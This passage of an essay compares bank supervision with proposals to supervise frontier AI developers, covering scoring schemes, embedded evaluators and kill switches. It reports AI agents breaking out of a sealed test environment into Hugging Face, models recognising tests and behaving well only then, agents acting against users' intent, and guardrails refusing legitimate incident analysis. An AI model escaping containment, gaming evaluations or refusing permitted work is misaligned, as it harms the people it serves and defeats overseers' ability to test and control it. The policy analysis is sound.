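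The reassurance the transcripts offer depends on why a risk is hidden. They are most useful for behaviour that nobody has measured, as long as developers search them and models keep writing down their reasoning. They are less useful when people misread the evidence, because when a model recognises a test and behaves well, its transcript looks just like a safe model's. They don't help with a risk that people have seen but not acted on. OpenAI, for example, knew about the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before it wrote to the agency.

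## How financial authorities watch AI

The bodies that governments created or strengthened after 2008 to spot dangers early spent much of 2026 on AI. Their job is to protect the financial system, so they mostly ask what AI could do to banks and markets. AI is in one way a fairer test of these bodies than the pandemic was, because they have had time to act before a crisis.

### Attacks, shared suppliers and trading models

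The authorities treat cyberattacks as the most urgent danger, because AI can make it faster and cheaper to find and exploit flaws in banks' software. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, describes a scenario from Britain's National Risk Register in which an attack on financial infrastructure overwrites its data. Repairs could take years, and people who no longer trusted their account balances might rush to withdraw their money. Even a bank with plenty of capital could suffer a run, because it couldn't prove how much it owed to whom. By September, software companies were issuing more security fixes, but nobody had yet seen widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws.

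Banks also rely on a small number of technology suppliers, including cloud companies and AI developers, so one supplier's failure could disrupt many banks on the same day.

Shared models could also cause trouble in trading. *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (Richter, 2026) quotes a speech that Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve gave on 16 November. Barr warned that traders who use a few similar models, trained on similar data, could all react to news in the same way at once. Someone could also plant a false story to mislead all the models together. Value-at-risk limits could already make many trading desks sell together before 2008, but herding among AI models would be faster. The evidence for some of Barr's other worries is thinner. For example, the research he cites on trading algorithms that learn to collude is theoretical.

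CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that Barr also warned in the speech that AI agents acting for ordinary customers could speed up bank runs. Silicon Valley Bank lost a quarter of its deposits in a day even though customers still had to decide for themselves to move their money.

### Data centres built on credit

AI companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, and nobody knows whether the returns will cover the debt. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, gives the main figures from the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026:

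| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Debt issued for advanced computing in all of 2023 | $130 billion |
| Debt issued for advanced computing in 2026, to October | over $680 billion |
| Seven large technology firms' debt, expected by the end of 2026 | over $800 billion |
| The same firms' signed leases that have not yet started | over $1 trillion |
| Their take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees | over $2 trillion |
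| Largest US banks' exposure to technology firms, data centres and related borrowers | close to $1 trillion |

A take-or-pay contract obliges a company to pay for something, such as electricity, even if it doesn't use it. A residual value guarantee is a promise that an asset will resell for at least a set price. Suppose a start-up borrows $8 billion to buy chips, and the chipmaker promises the lenders that the chips will fetch at least $5 billion if the start-up defaults. If demand for AI then collapses and the chips fetch only $2 billion, the chipmaker owes $3 billion just when its own sales are falling. AIG had a similar problem, since it had to hand over the most cash under its contracts when it was already in trouble.

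Chipmakers and large cloud companies have also put more than $100 billion into smaller AI companies, which use the money to buy or rent chips from these same investors. Barr calls this circular financing. Some of the chipmakers' sales are therefore weak evidence of what customers will eventually pay for AI.

The $3 trillion of leases, contracts and guarantees is an undiscounted maximum, not an estimate of losses, and it includes rent and electricity for data centres that the companies expect to use. The banks' direct losses also look manageable. A 10% loss on their $1 trillion exposure would be $100 billion, whereas the banks in the 2026 stress test all passed with projected loan losses of $708 billion. Barr is less concerned about direct losses than about fire sales, because the debt behind the boom is still limited.

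These arrangements let strong companies support weaker borrowers without an immediate effect on their own balance sheets, much as banks supported their commercial-paper vehicles before 2007. But investors can't withdraw from a lease or a long-term bond the way they stopped renewing commercial paper. Schroeder notes that the support could protect the wider system if the largest firms absorbed the losses. This time the Federal Reserve has also published a total before any large loss, although none of its five previous reports had a section on data-centre borrowing.

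### What the authorities did in 2026

On 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of large banks at short notice to discuss Claude Mythos, a new model from the AI developer Anthropic. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), Anthropic said that Mythos could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to. The heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs were among those summoned. Every bank on the list was systemically important, and some of Bloomberg's unnamed sources took Powell's presence as a sign that officials saw a risk to the whole system. The Bank of Canada met Canadian banks three days later.

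This was much faster than anything the Financial Stability Oversight Council has done by designation. But the officials could act early because Anthropic had talked to them about the model before its limited release. Anthropic had also chosen to give the model first to a few companies, including JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems. If a developer had kept quiet, the regulators would have learned about its model when everyone else did.

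In May, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency postponed some cyber examinations of the largest banks to give them time to strengthen their systems, according to unnamed sources cited in *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026). JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said his bank had hundreds of people working on the problem full time, and examiners would presumably have needed some of the same specialists. But postponing examinations deprives supervisors of an independent check on the banks' defences when those defences matter most. The sources said examiners were still discussing cyber risks with the banks, so a short delay seems reasonable, but a long one would leave supervisors relying on the banks' own accounts of their progress.

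The Bank of England said in its July report that advances in frontier AI had increased the risks from cyberattacks and technical failures. It also called the pace of AI investment historically unprecedented, though it found little evidence that AI companies were crowding out other borrowers. It published a framework for monitoring how AI affects the economy and financial markets, but left the countercyclical buffer at 2%. That was probably right, because the buffer applies to banks' lending in Britain, where households and companies have fairly low debts, and raising it would do little about American data centres.

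On 31 August, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. He called the cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system and told firms to prepare for disruption that hits many of them at once. According to Martin, he also warned that many countries lack safeguards on how developers build and release advanced models. A financial official's call for rules on AI developers is striking, and it suggests that he doubted banks could deal with the problem alone.

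The US Council has an AI working group, and Council members heard a presentation on the group's work in July (U.S. Treasury). Between March and May, the Council and the Treasury held four roundtables for financial firms, technology companies and regulators. In November Kevin Warsh, Powell's successor, said that Federal Reserve staff had begun to model AI scenarios ranging from a growth boom to a disappointment.

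### The Federal Reserve's November survey

In the November report's survey, 87% of market contacts named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. Infobae's *Casi nueve de cada diez consultados por la Reserva Federal* (2026) reports that the New York Fed surveyed 23 people at securities dealers, banks, investment funds and advisory firms in September and October, so 20 of them named AI. In the spring, 10 of 20 (50%) had named it. The share in autumn 2025 was 30%, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Survey Finds Increased Worries About AI’s Impact on Financial Stability*.

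The groups are small, but the rise since spring is probably more than noise. If the New York Fed had picked both groups at random and opinion hadn't changed, there would be roughly a 1% chance of a rise this large. But the respondents are its contacts, not a random sample, and others in finance may worry less. The report also states that the answers are not the views of the Federal Reserve.

The 87% figure combines several worries. Some contacts feared that disappointing profits would bring down share prices, while others worried about cyberattacks or complicated financing. A regulator would respond to each differently. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) gives separate figures for two related risks. The figure for cyberattacks rose from 20% to 43%, and the figure for a fall in risky assets rose from 35% to 52%.

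The survey also does not measure how likely these risks are. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*, from the spring, says that such discussions are meant to identify the events that would be of greatest concern "should they occur". A contact can therefore name a risk she thinks is quite unlikely.

The answers also seem to follow the news. In the spring, geopolitical risks came first, and mentions of private credit rose from 22% to 50%. By November, private credit had dropped out of the five most-cited risks, although private credit funds were still limiting withdrawals. People who name a risk also don't necessarily reduce their own exposure to it, since the same report found hedge-fund leverage at a record high.

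The survey is still useful as a list of things to investigate. A supervisor who hears the same worry from 20 people can ask each of their firms what it would lose if that worry came true.

### Little power over AI developers

None of these bodies supervises AI developers. The Federal Reserve can tell a bank to repair its software, but it can't tell Anthropic to delay a model. The US Council can designate a nonbank only if at least 85% of its revenue or assets comes from financial activities, which rules out an AI developer. The Financial Stability Board has no legal power even over banks, so Bailey could only make requests in his letter.

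Britain and the EU have gone further by giving financial authorities some power over important suppliers. A 2023 British law lets the Treasury designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Financial regulators can then require the company to test its resilience, report incidents and follow their directions. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025. A year later, a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any company.

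The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires every financial firm it covers to keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. European supervisors combine the registers to see which suppliers many firms use and which would be hard to replace. In November 2025 they named 19 critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. They can inspect these companies and fine them for withholding information. If a supplier ignores their recommendations, national authorities can ultimately make banks stop using it, but this is hard to do when banks can't easily replace the supplier.

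The registers address the kind of information gap that hid how many banks relied on AIG. They could show how many banks rely on an AI model, as long as banks also report the models inside products they buy from other companies. But both regimes apply to suppliers through the services they sell to financial firms, so they give supervisors little help when a criminal uses an AI model to attack a bank that has no contract with the model's developer.

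### AI as a tool for banks and supervisors

The US Treasury also sees a danger in using too little AI. In *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* (2026), Christina Skinner, the official responsible for the Council, says old rules can make firms reluctant to innovate, and that this reluctance "can become a source of financial stability risk".

She is probably right about cyber defence. If attackers use AI to find flaws, a bank that can't use it to search its own software will find them later than the attackers do. The argument is weaker for lending or trading. A bank that is slow to let AI approve loans may lose business to its rivals, but it doesn't endanger them, and banks that all rush to adopt the same few models add to the dependence that worries Bailey. Firms that sell AI or want to use it also took part in the roundtables behind the Treasury's statement, and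 they were likely to complain more about the rules than about the risks.

Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to help supervisors much more with routine work than with preventing crises. Checking whether a bank follows its capital rules suits AI because there is a lot of data, the rules change slowly and a mistake usually does limited damage. Crises are too rare and varied to suit AI as well, and the authorities' aims can change during one. For example, an AI system trained on Switzerland's bail-in plan for Credit Suisse would have been trained for the wrong outcome.

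Some crisis prevention work is routine, though. AI could read thousands of leases and guarantees to find out who has promised to cover whose losses, without predicting when a boom will end. But Danielsson and Uthemann's warning about the market for AI tools would still apply. If supervisors and banks buy their analysis from the same few companies, they may all overlook the same risk.

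## Proposals to supervise AI developers as banks are supervised

Financial authorities have little power over AI developers, so several people have proposed giving other bodies the powers that bank supervisors have. An early example is *The AI power paradox* (2023), by Ian Bremmer, who runs the political consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then led the AI developer Inflection AI. It proposed three international arrangements: a scientific panel to establish the facts about AI, an arms-control regime for the US and China, and a Geotechnology Stability Board modelled on the Financial Stability Board.

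The Geotechnology Stability Board would look for weaknesses that could lead to an AI crisis and coordinate national regulators if one came. It would deal directly with the largest AI companies, as financial authorities do with the largest banks. Unlike the Financial Stability Board, it could also take down an extremely dangerous model that someone had uploaded, or tell national authorities to do so. That might not achieve much, because other people may already have copied the model. Bremmer and Suleyman mention that one of Meta's models leaked onto the internet within days of its debut.

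The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel in 2025, a year after an advisory body that included Bremmer recommended one. A crisis board is harder to set up because governments would have to give it authority over companies they see as national assets. Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) expresses the hope that such bodies could sit "above" geopolitics, and describes macroprudential regulation as already largely above normal politics. The American record doesn't support that description, since each new administration has rewritten the Financial Stability Oversight Council's guidance on designation.

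### Mehta's early-warning system

Mehta offers a much more detailed design for overseeing the models that developers use internally. It combines a reporting chain for dangerous findings with scores that determine which safeguards a model needs. He proposes it as a voluntary pilot. Nobody has tried it, and his paper contains no experiments.

Whoever finds a problem, such as a developer's own testers, outside researchers or a government institute, reports it to a government coordinator. Reportable problems include dangerous abilities, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches, and flaws such as hidden backdoors. The coordinator sorts the reports by severity and sends each to a response group for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, or theft and sabotage. The groups agree beforehand on what they will do, such as cutting a model off from the network.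 In the US, Mehta would have the Commerce Department's export-control bureau receive the reports and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, assess them. Neither can currently force anyone to report.

The coordinator could also notice patterns across companies. If the same trick for getting around safeguards works on two developers' models, others may be vulnerable too. No supervisor had this kind of overview of the banks that relied on AIG.

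A reporting chain might have helped at OpenAI, where a team saw forbidden network traffic in May 2026 and nobody acted on it for weeks. But the team would first have had to recognise that the traffic was worth reporting.

The second part of the design uses three scores. Effective compute-at-risk estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

compute-at-risk = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the computing used to train the model, measured in FLOP (basic arithmetic operations). *A* is the model's autonomy, and *R* is its reach, meaning the share of other systems and users it could affect. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry.

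Weighted red-team hours measure how hard people have tried to make the model misbehave, which AI developers call red-teaming. Each tester's hours count as

hours × independence × access

Access scores 1.0 if testers can examine the whole model and 0.2 if they can only send it questions. Finally, the alignment robustness score, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model refuses dangerous requests, follows its rules and restrains its use of tools when testers put it under pressure.

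A model with high compute-at-risk, few weighted hours or low robustness would need stricter safeguards, much as a bank with riskier assets needs more capital. Developers whose failure could harm the whole sector would face stricter requirements for all their models.

Requirements would also tighten when the whole sector sped up. A Capability Surge Index would track how fast the major developers' combined compute-at-risk had grown over recent weeks or months, along with their benchmark results and any dangerous-capability thresholds they had crossed. The index would be a guide, like the credit-to-GDP gap, and the coordinator would have to respond to it publicly but could decide not to tighten. Requirements would ease when progress slowed, which Mehta thinks would help the system survive changes of government.

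### The example of Model X

Mehta's appendix scores an imaginary Model X, which about 400 researchers use inside a major developer. Training it took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It scores about 0.70 for autonomy (plausible range 0.55 to 0.85) because it has many tools but can't deploy code on its own. It scores about 0.15 for reach (range 0.10 to 0.25) because it can write to a software pipeline that feeds the company's products.

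- Best estimate: 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵
- Cautious estimate: 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10²⁵

Model X falls in the strictest tier because the design uses the cautious estimate, which is above the tier's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵. A developer that discloses less is more likely to be placed in a stricter tier, because its ranges are wider. The uncertainty about reach matters more to Model X's result than the developer's partial disclosure of the model's tools, which Mehta blames. Proving that autonomy was exactly 0.70 would still leave the cautious estimate at 5.25 × 10²⁵, while proving that reach was exactly 0.15 would lower it to 3.8 × 10²⁵, below the threshold.

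| Testers of Model X | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours and a robustness score of 0.75. Model X has only 588 hours, and it scores 0.62 because it behaves less consistently on long tasks. It therefore loses access to the software pipeline until someone has audited it, and can send data only to approved destinations. The developer can't give it more users or tools, and must have it independently evaluated before the coordinator reconsiders its tier.

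### Do the scores measure the danger?

A model in a sealed test environment has a reach close to zero, so its compute-at-risk is also close to zero, however capable it is. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be in such an environment in July 2026, before they broke into Hugging Face. Mehta anticipates this problem and proposes that the coordinator recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changes, and that the most capable models have a small minimum value for reach.

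Neither fix seems sufficient. The coordinator can't recalculate the score after a breakout until someone notices the breakout. If the minimum reach were 0.02, a sealed Model X would score 4.2 × 10²⁴, less than a tenth of the strictest tier's threshold. The minimum reach would have to be about 0.24 to put it in that tier, which is more than Mehta estimates for the same model with 400 users.

The weights matter a lot, and Mehta acknowledges that they are placeholders. Model X is 412 weighted hours short, which the developer could make up with about 1,370 more hours from its own staff. That is eight months' work for one employee. The compulsory independent evaluation would partly prevent this, and Mehta wants a pilot to give less credit for repeated tests of the same weaknesses.

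Developers would also try to improve their scores without making their models safer, just as banks game risk weights. Mehta considers this the most important structural weakness of his design. He proposes standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, and would require developers to publish the standard score beside their own and let outside auditors check both. The tables would work like Basel's output floor, which reduces the gain from gaming but doesn't eliminate it. They wouldn't help with the robustness score, because a model that recognises tests could score well even if its developer was honest.

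A less obvious flaw in the Capability Surge Index is that it could miss a rise in autonomy across the whole industry. Mehta measures autonomy and reach relative to the industry leader and sees this as an advantage. But if every developer doubled its models' autonomy, every score would stay the same, and so would the main part of the index, when it ought to rise. A long credit boom is similarly hard to detect because it raises the trend used to calculate the credit gap. The benchmark results in the index might still reveal the rise in autonomy, but a fixed scale for autonomy would be safer.

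### Supervisors assigned to one company

Supervisors of the largest banks monitor them closely as well as scoring them. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight most important American banking groups. Such a team reads daily and weekly reports, meets managers regularly, asks how they became comfortable with a decision, and investigates in depth when something looks wrong. The team can work from outside the bank's building, as British supervisors usually do. Its right to see almost anything and its discretion to act on what it finds are the important parts of the arrangement.

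This approach, often called continuous supervision, suits AI in some ways. Only a few companies develop frontier AI, and some of the greatest dangers may arise between releases, when no product is due for testing.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised something that sounds similar. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made the same promise. The details so far fall well short of bank supervision:

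| | Who pays | What they can see | Can they stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank examiners | The state or a levy on banks | Almost any document or employee | Yes |
| Anthropic's first evaluator | Anthropic | Access comparable to an employee's, details unsettled | No |
| OpenAI's first four assessors | METR, at least, takes no money from AI companies | Selected models, records and staff | No |

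*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) names Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as Anthropic's first partner. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for now but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers argued in a public letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*), so it seems not to meet that standard.

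Money shouldn't be the main obstacle to independence. Together the two companies expect to spend about $400 million a year. If a supervisor cost $1 million a year, a team of 20 at each of six developers would cost $120 million a year. Who controls the money matters more, since a developer that hires its own evaluators can replace them.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the testing organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements give them real access, including to unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, but the assignments are short and narrow. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against the company. Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's alignment tests, and METR will study misbehaviour in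 a single large training run. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, whereas bank supervisors usually start with how a bank manages its risks.

In many cases OpenAI can approve the individual assessors (Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026)). Apollo's staff must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't pre-approved, and none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replies that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

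Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people for mishandling company information. Two of them believe they were really fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes (CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)).

Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets*. Anthropic replied that it lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it removes confidential information but doesn't seek approval over whole reports. Bank supervisors keep most of their findings secret too, but they can still order a bank to change. Evaluators without that power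 have little influence unless they can publish.

### An outsider who can stop a developer

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that an evaluator without the power to stop anything is only an auditor. They want each frontier developer to have an outside supervisor with an employee's access, paid from a fund that all the developers contribute to. The supervisor would take a concern to a named senior manager, then the board, then an independent body, with a deadline at each step. If that failed, the supervisor could block actions on a short published list, such as starting a very large training run, releasing a very capable model, or letting agents operate outside a test environment.

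They would begin with a contract, because a law takes longer. Banking offers a precedent. Before the Federal Reserve existed, New York's banks policed one another through a shared clearing house, which could inspect a member rumoured to be in trouble and expel it if it failed. But a developer facing a stop that would cost it years of work could simply leave the contract, as Rosenbacke and colleagues concede, so lasting supervision would need a law. They also suggest that stops on training and release should take effect only once enough developers have signed, so that the first to sign doesn't fall behind. (Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions.)

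They also want developers to publish how long each new generation of models takes to build and how long an independent team takes to check it. Suppose a developer finishes a generation every four months, and one team needs six months to review each. After two years, the developer will have built six generations and the team will have reviewed three. Developers would therefore have to state in advance which checks must be complete before they take the next step.

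The argument about authority seems right, but authority is not enough. Supervisors had the power to force Silicon Valley Bank to change, but waited too long to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise this problem and want developers to disclose whether anyone has ever used or tested the power to stop them.

### What existing rules cover

| Function in finance | Nearest equivalent for AI in late 2026 |
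|---|---|
| Designating important firms | The EU AI Act's class of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Stress tests | Model evaluations and adversarial tests under the same Act |
| Public disclosure | State laws in California and New York |
| Outside audit | The voluntary White House accord |
| Power to stop a risky activity | The European Commission's power over models on the EU market |
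| Countercyclical buffer | None |
| Living wills | No legal requirement for a shutdown plan |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a thirtieth of what Model X used. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it for refusing. The power to restrict or withdraw models is the closest to a supervisor's power to stop a company, but it mostly doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. The Act also designates models one by one, so it doesn't directly address weaknesses that several developers share.

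American rules rely more on disclosure. California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks and test results, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic would also require regular risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator. The company had backed a transparency bill in Illinois, but in June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that transparency was no longer enough and called for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*).

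In the White House accord of 29 September, six companies promised to monitor their systems and work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI cites it as a reason for its November agreements (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). But it sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise.

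Even a compulsory test may not prevent a release. One proposed US framework would have CAISI evaluate every frontier model before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI couldn't block a release, and that developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would often miss that deadline.

No rule for AI developers yet tightens when the whole sector speeds up, as the countercyclical buffer does for banks. Shutdown plans have, if anything, become less common. Mehta notes that in 2026 Anthropic replaced the commitments to pause in its earlier safety policy with roadmaps and risk reports.

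### Objections to any AI supervisor

Supervisors may come to side with the companies they watch, which is called regulatory capture. The risk is greatest when the same supervisors spend years at one company, but rotating them would waste the knowledge that makes them useful. AI worsens the problem because few people have the necessary skills, and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to. Critics question even METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, although it takes no money from AI companies. Mehta suggests publishing records of private meetings and making officials wait before they can join developers. Both would help, but long waiting periods would also make it harder to recruit good people.

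Supervision could also protect large companies from competition. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion but 10% for one that earns $500 million. Mehta would therefore exempt small projects and concentrate on the most important developers. This is sensible, but smaller companies may then avoid growing past the threshold for supervision, and large ones will lobby to raise it, as American banks did.

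A government could also abuse its power over developers. Mehta worries that officials might use safety reports to spy on companies, demand secret access to their models or punish those that fall out of favour. He would limit what the coordinator may collect, allow appeals to the courts and make the law expire unless legislators renew it. An expiry date is easier to justify for this law than for bank capital rules, because a government is less likely to use those rules against its critics. Appeals would offer less protection than they seem to, because courts can be slow. MetLife waited about 14 months for a court to overturn its designation, and a developer that had to stop training for that long might never catch up.

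The most serious objection at present is probably that supervision could give false assurance. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative about other settings. The METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment" than human researchers. A formal score based on evidence like this could look much more reliable than it is. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed their regulator's stress test until the government had to take them over.

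Mehta replies that he is borrowing the purpose of the financial tools, not their exact form, and that exercises should test his scores before anyone relies on them. That is a good answer if the exercises can prove him wrong. One such exercise would be to score OpenAI's research model using only what the company knew in June 2026, and check whether Mehta's system would have required stronger safeguards before the agents broke out.

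## Where the comparison between finance and AI fails

Mehta concedes that his comparison with bank regulation fails in several ways. Nobody can audit a developer's capabilities the way they would a balance sheet, no market price reflects the developer's risk, capability changes much faster than credit, and no central bank could stop a misbehaving model from spreading. AI also has no history of catastrophes to learn from, some of the harm might be permanent, and a model may be able to distinguish a test from real use. Several of these differences matter less than they seem, because the financial tools never worked as neatly as the comparison suggests.

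### No balance sheet to audit

A bank's assets always equal its debt plus its equity, and most entries also appear in somebody else's accounts. If a bank claims that a company owes it $10 million, an auditor can ask the company. There is no similar equation for an AI model's capabilities, and no other party holds a matching record that an auditor could use to check a developer's report that its model can't help anyone build a weapon.

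The best reply is that bank figures are estimates too. Silicon Valley Bank reported a CET1 ratio of 12% when its losses on bonds had used up nearly all its capital. Michael Hsu, a former US bank regulator, adds in a note for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that even the categories can be wrong. Before 2008, regulators treated a safe company's bond and a slice of repackaged mortgages alike if both were rated AAA. Before 2023, they sorted deposits in several ways, but in that year's bank run the most important distinction was whether the government insured them. Mehta says risk-weighted assets have been useful despite being estimates, so a rough score for AI might be useful too.

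Equity measures safety and also absorbs losses, including ones that nobody foresaw. A model's robustness score is just a measurement, so if it is wrong, the only protection is whatever safeguards the developer has built.

### No market price for a developer's risk

Lenders and shareholders reprice a bank's risk every day. Nobody does this for the danger an AI developer poses to outsiders, and the developer's share price wouldn't reflect that danger either, because shareholders can lose no more than their investment. Rosenbacke and colleagues complain that investors mostly price the speed of AI development instead of its risk.

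An AI supervisor would lack the signal that bank supervisors get from market prices, but this is probably the least important difference, because that signal has mostly come too late. Before 2008, most market prices looked reassuring until late, and when the subprime index did fall, traders treated it as other people's problem.

### No past catastrophes to calibrate from

Economists chose the thresholds for the credit-to-GDP gap by studying dozens of past crises, but AI has had no catastrophe to study. Going a few years without one is almost no evidence of safety. If the chance of a catastrophe were 2% a year, there would still be an even chance of going 34 years without one.

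Danielsson and Uthemann would reply that finance is hardly better off than AI, since financial crises are also rare and differ from one another. They distinguish between risk that can be estimated statistically from past prices and risk that comes from people reacting to one another, which becomes visible only under extreme stress. Long price histories are little help with the second kind.

AI does have many small failures to study. METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026). In Copenhagen Business School's *Learning from failure*, Kristina Dahlin notes that most errors don't lead to failures. An organisation that studies only its disasters therefore ignores most of the evidence about its mistakes. Developers could check whether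 an indicator, such as the number of unauthorised messages between agents, tends to rise before a breach. That would calibrate the indicator for breaches like those seen so far, but developers could only guess whether it would also predict a much larger loss of control.

### Systems that recognise the test

Banks know when a stress test is coming, and they can buy whatever assets have risks that the published models underestimate. So it isn't new for the subject of a test to adapt to it.

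A bank has to change its balance sheet to do this, though, and an examiner can find the change. A model can behave well in one conversation and badly in the next without any change to its software. But a developer can study a model in ways that no supervisor can study a bank, by running it a million times with small variations, reading its written reasoning and examining its internal workings. These advantages shrink if the model's reasoning stops reflecting what it is going to do.

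### Months instead of years

Financial supervision is slow because credit cycles are slow. Banks get up to 12 months' notice of a higher countercyclical buffer, and the last stage of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's designation of MetLife took 17 months. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario in which a developer's computing power doubles every six months, so it would quadruple during a 12-month notice period. The scenario also uses the AI Futures Project's forecast that, at full speed, AI would go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually everything in 18 months. That forecast may be far too fast, but if it were right, AI could make that entire advance before the Council finished the last stage of a designation that took slightly longer than MetLife's.

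Mehta replies that a supervisor can measure growth over weeks or a few quarters. He adds a faster trigger, under which a model that crosses a dangerous threshold in a test immediately faces tighter controls. Stock exchanges already work like this. As Rosenbacke and colleagues note, they halt trading when prices move by an amount fixed in advance, so nobody has to make the decision in a panic. Such triggers largely answer the objection for dangers that somebody has thought of and can test for, but they don't help with the others, which need human judgement and therefore time.

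### No lender of last resort

A central bank can end a run because it can create all the cash that people are demanding. Mehta says that no equivalent exists for a misaligned AI system once it has spread, so the precautions have to work the first time.

As partial substitutes, a developer can switch a model off, cancel its credentials and restore damaged systems from backups. The Los Angeles Times reports that US politicians responded to the July incident with a bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require AI companies to create a single point from which to shut their AI down. A switch only works on copies the company controls. Using it could also cause harm, because hospitals or banks that relied on the model would all lose it at once, whereas emergency lending keeps banks open.

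Emergency help also has to be ready beforehand. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading American models, the models' safety guardrails made them refuse, so it had to use a Chinese model. Credit Suisse had a similar problem when it hadn't prepared enough collateral to borrow from its central bank. Both problems are fairly easy to prevent.

### What if the harm is permanent?

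Hacker and colleagues include potential irreversibility among their four criteria for systemic risk, so the idea isn't unique to AI. One estimate is that the 2008 crisis left Americans permanently about 7% poorer, but their economy survived and they could write new rules for it.

Permanent catastrophe is also harder to reach than it may sound. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes several barriers between a dangerous capability and an irreversible outcome. The system may lack the permissions it needs, its developer may never deploy it, or people may contain the failure. Even a very widespread catastrophe could leave enough people, knowledge and institutions for humanity to recover. These barriers make permanent harm less likely but don't rule it out, and a simple model shows why the remaining probability matters so much.

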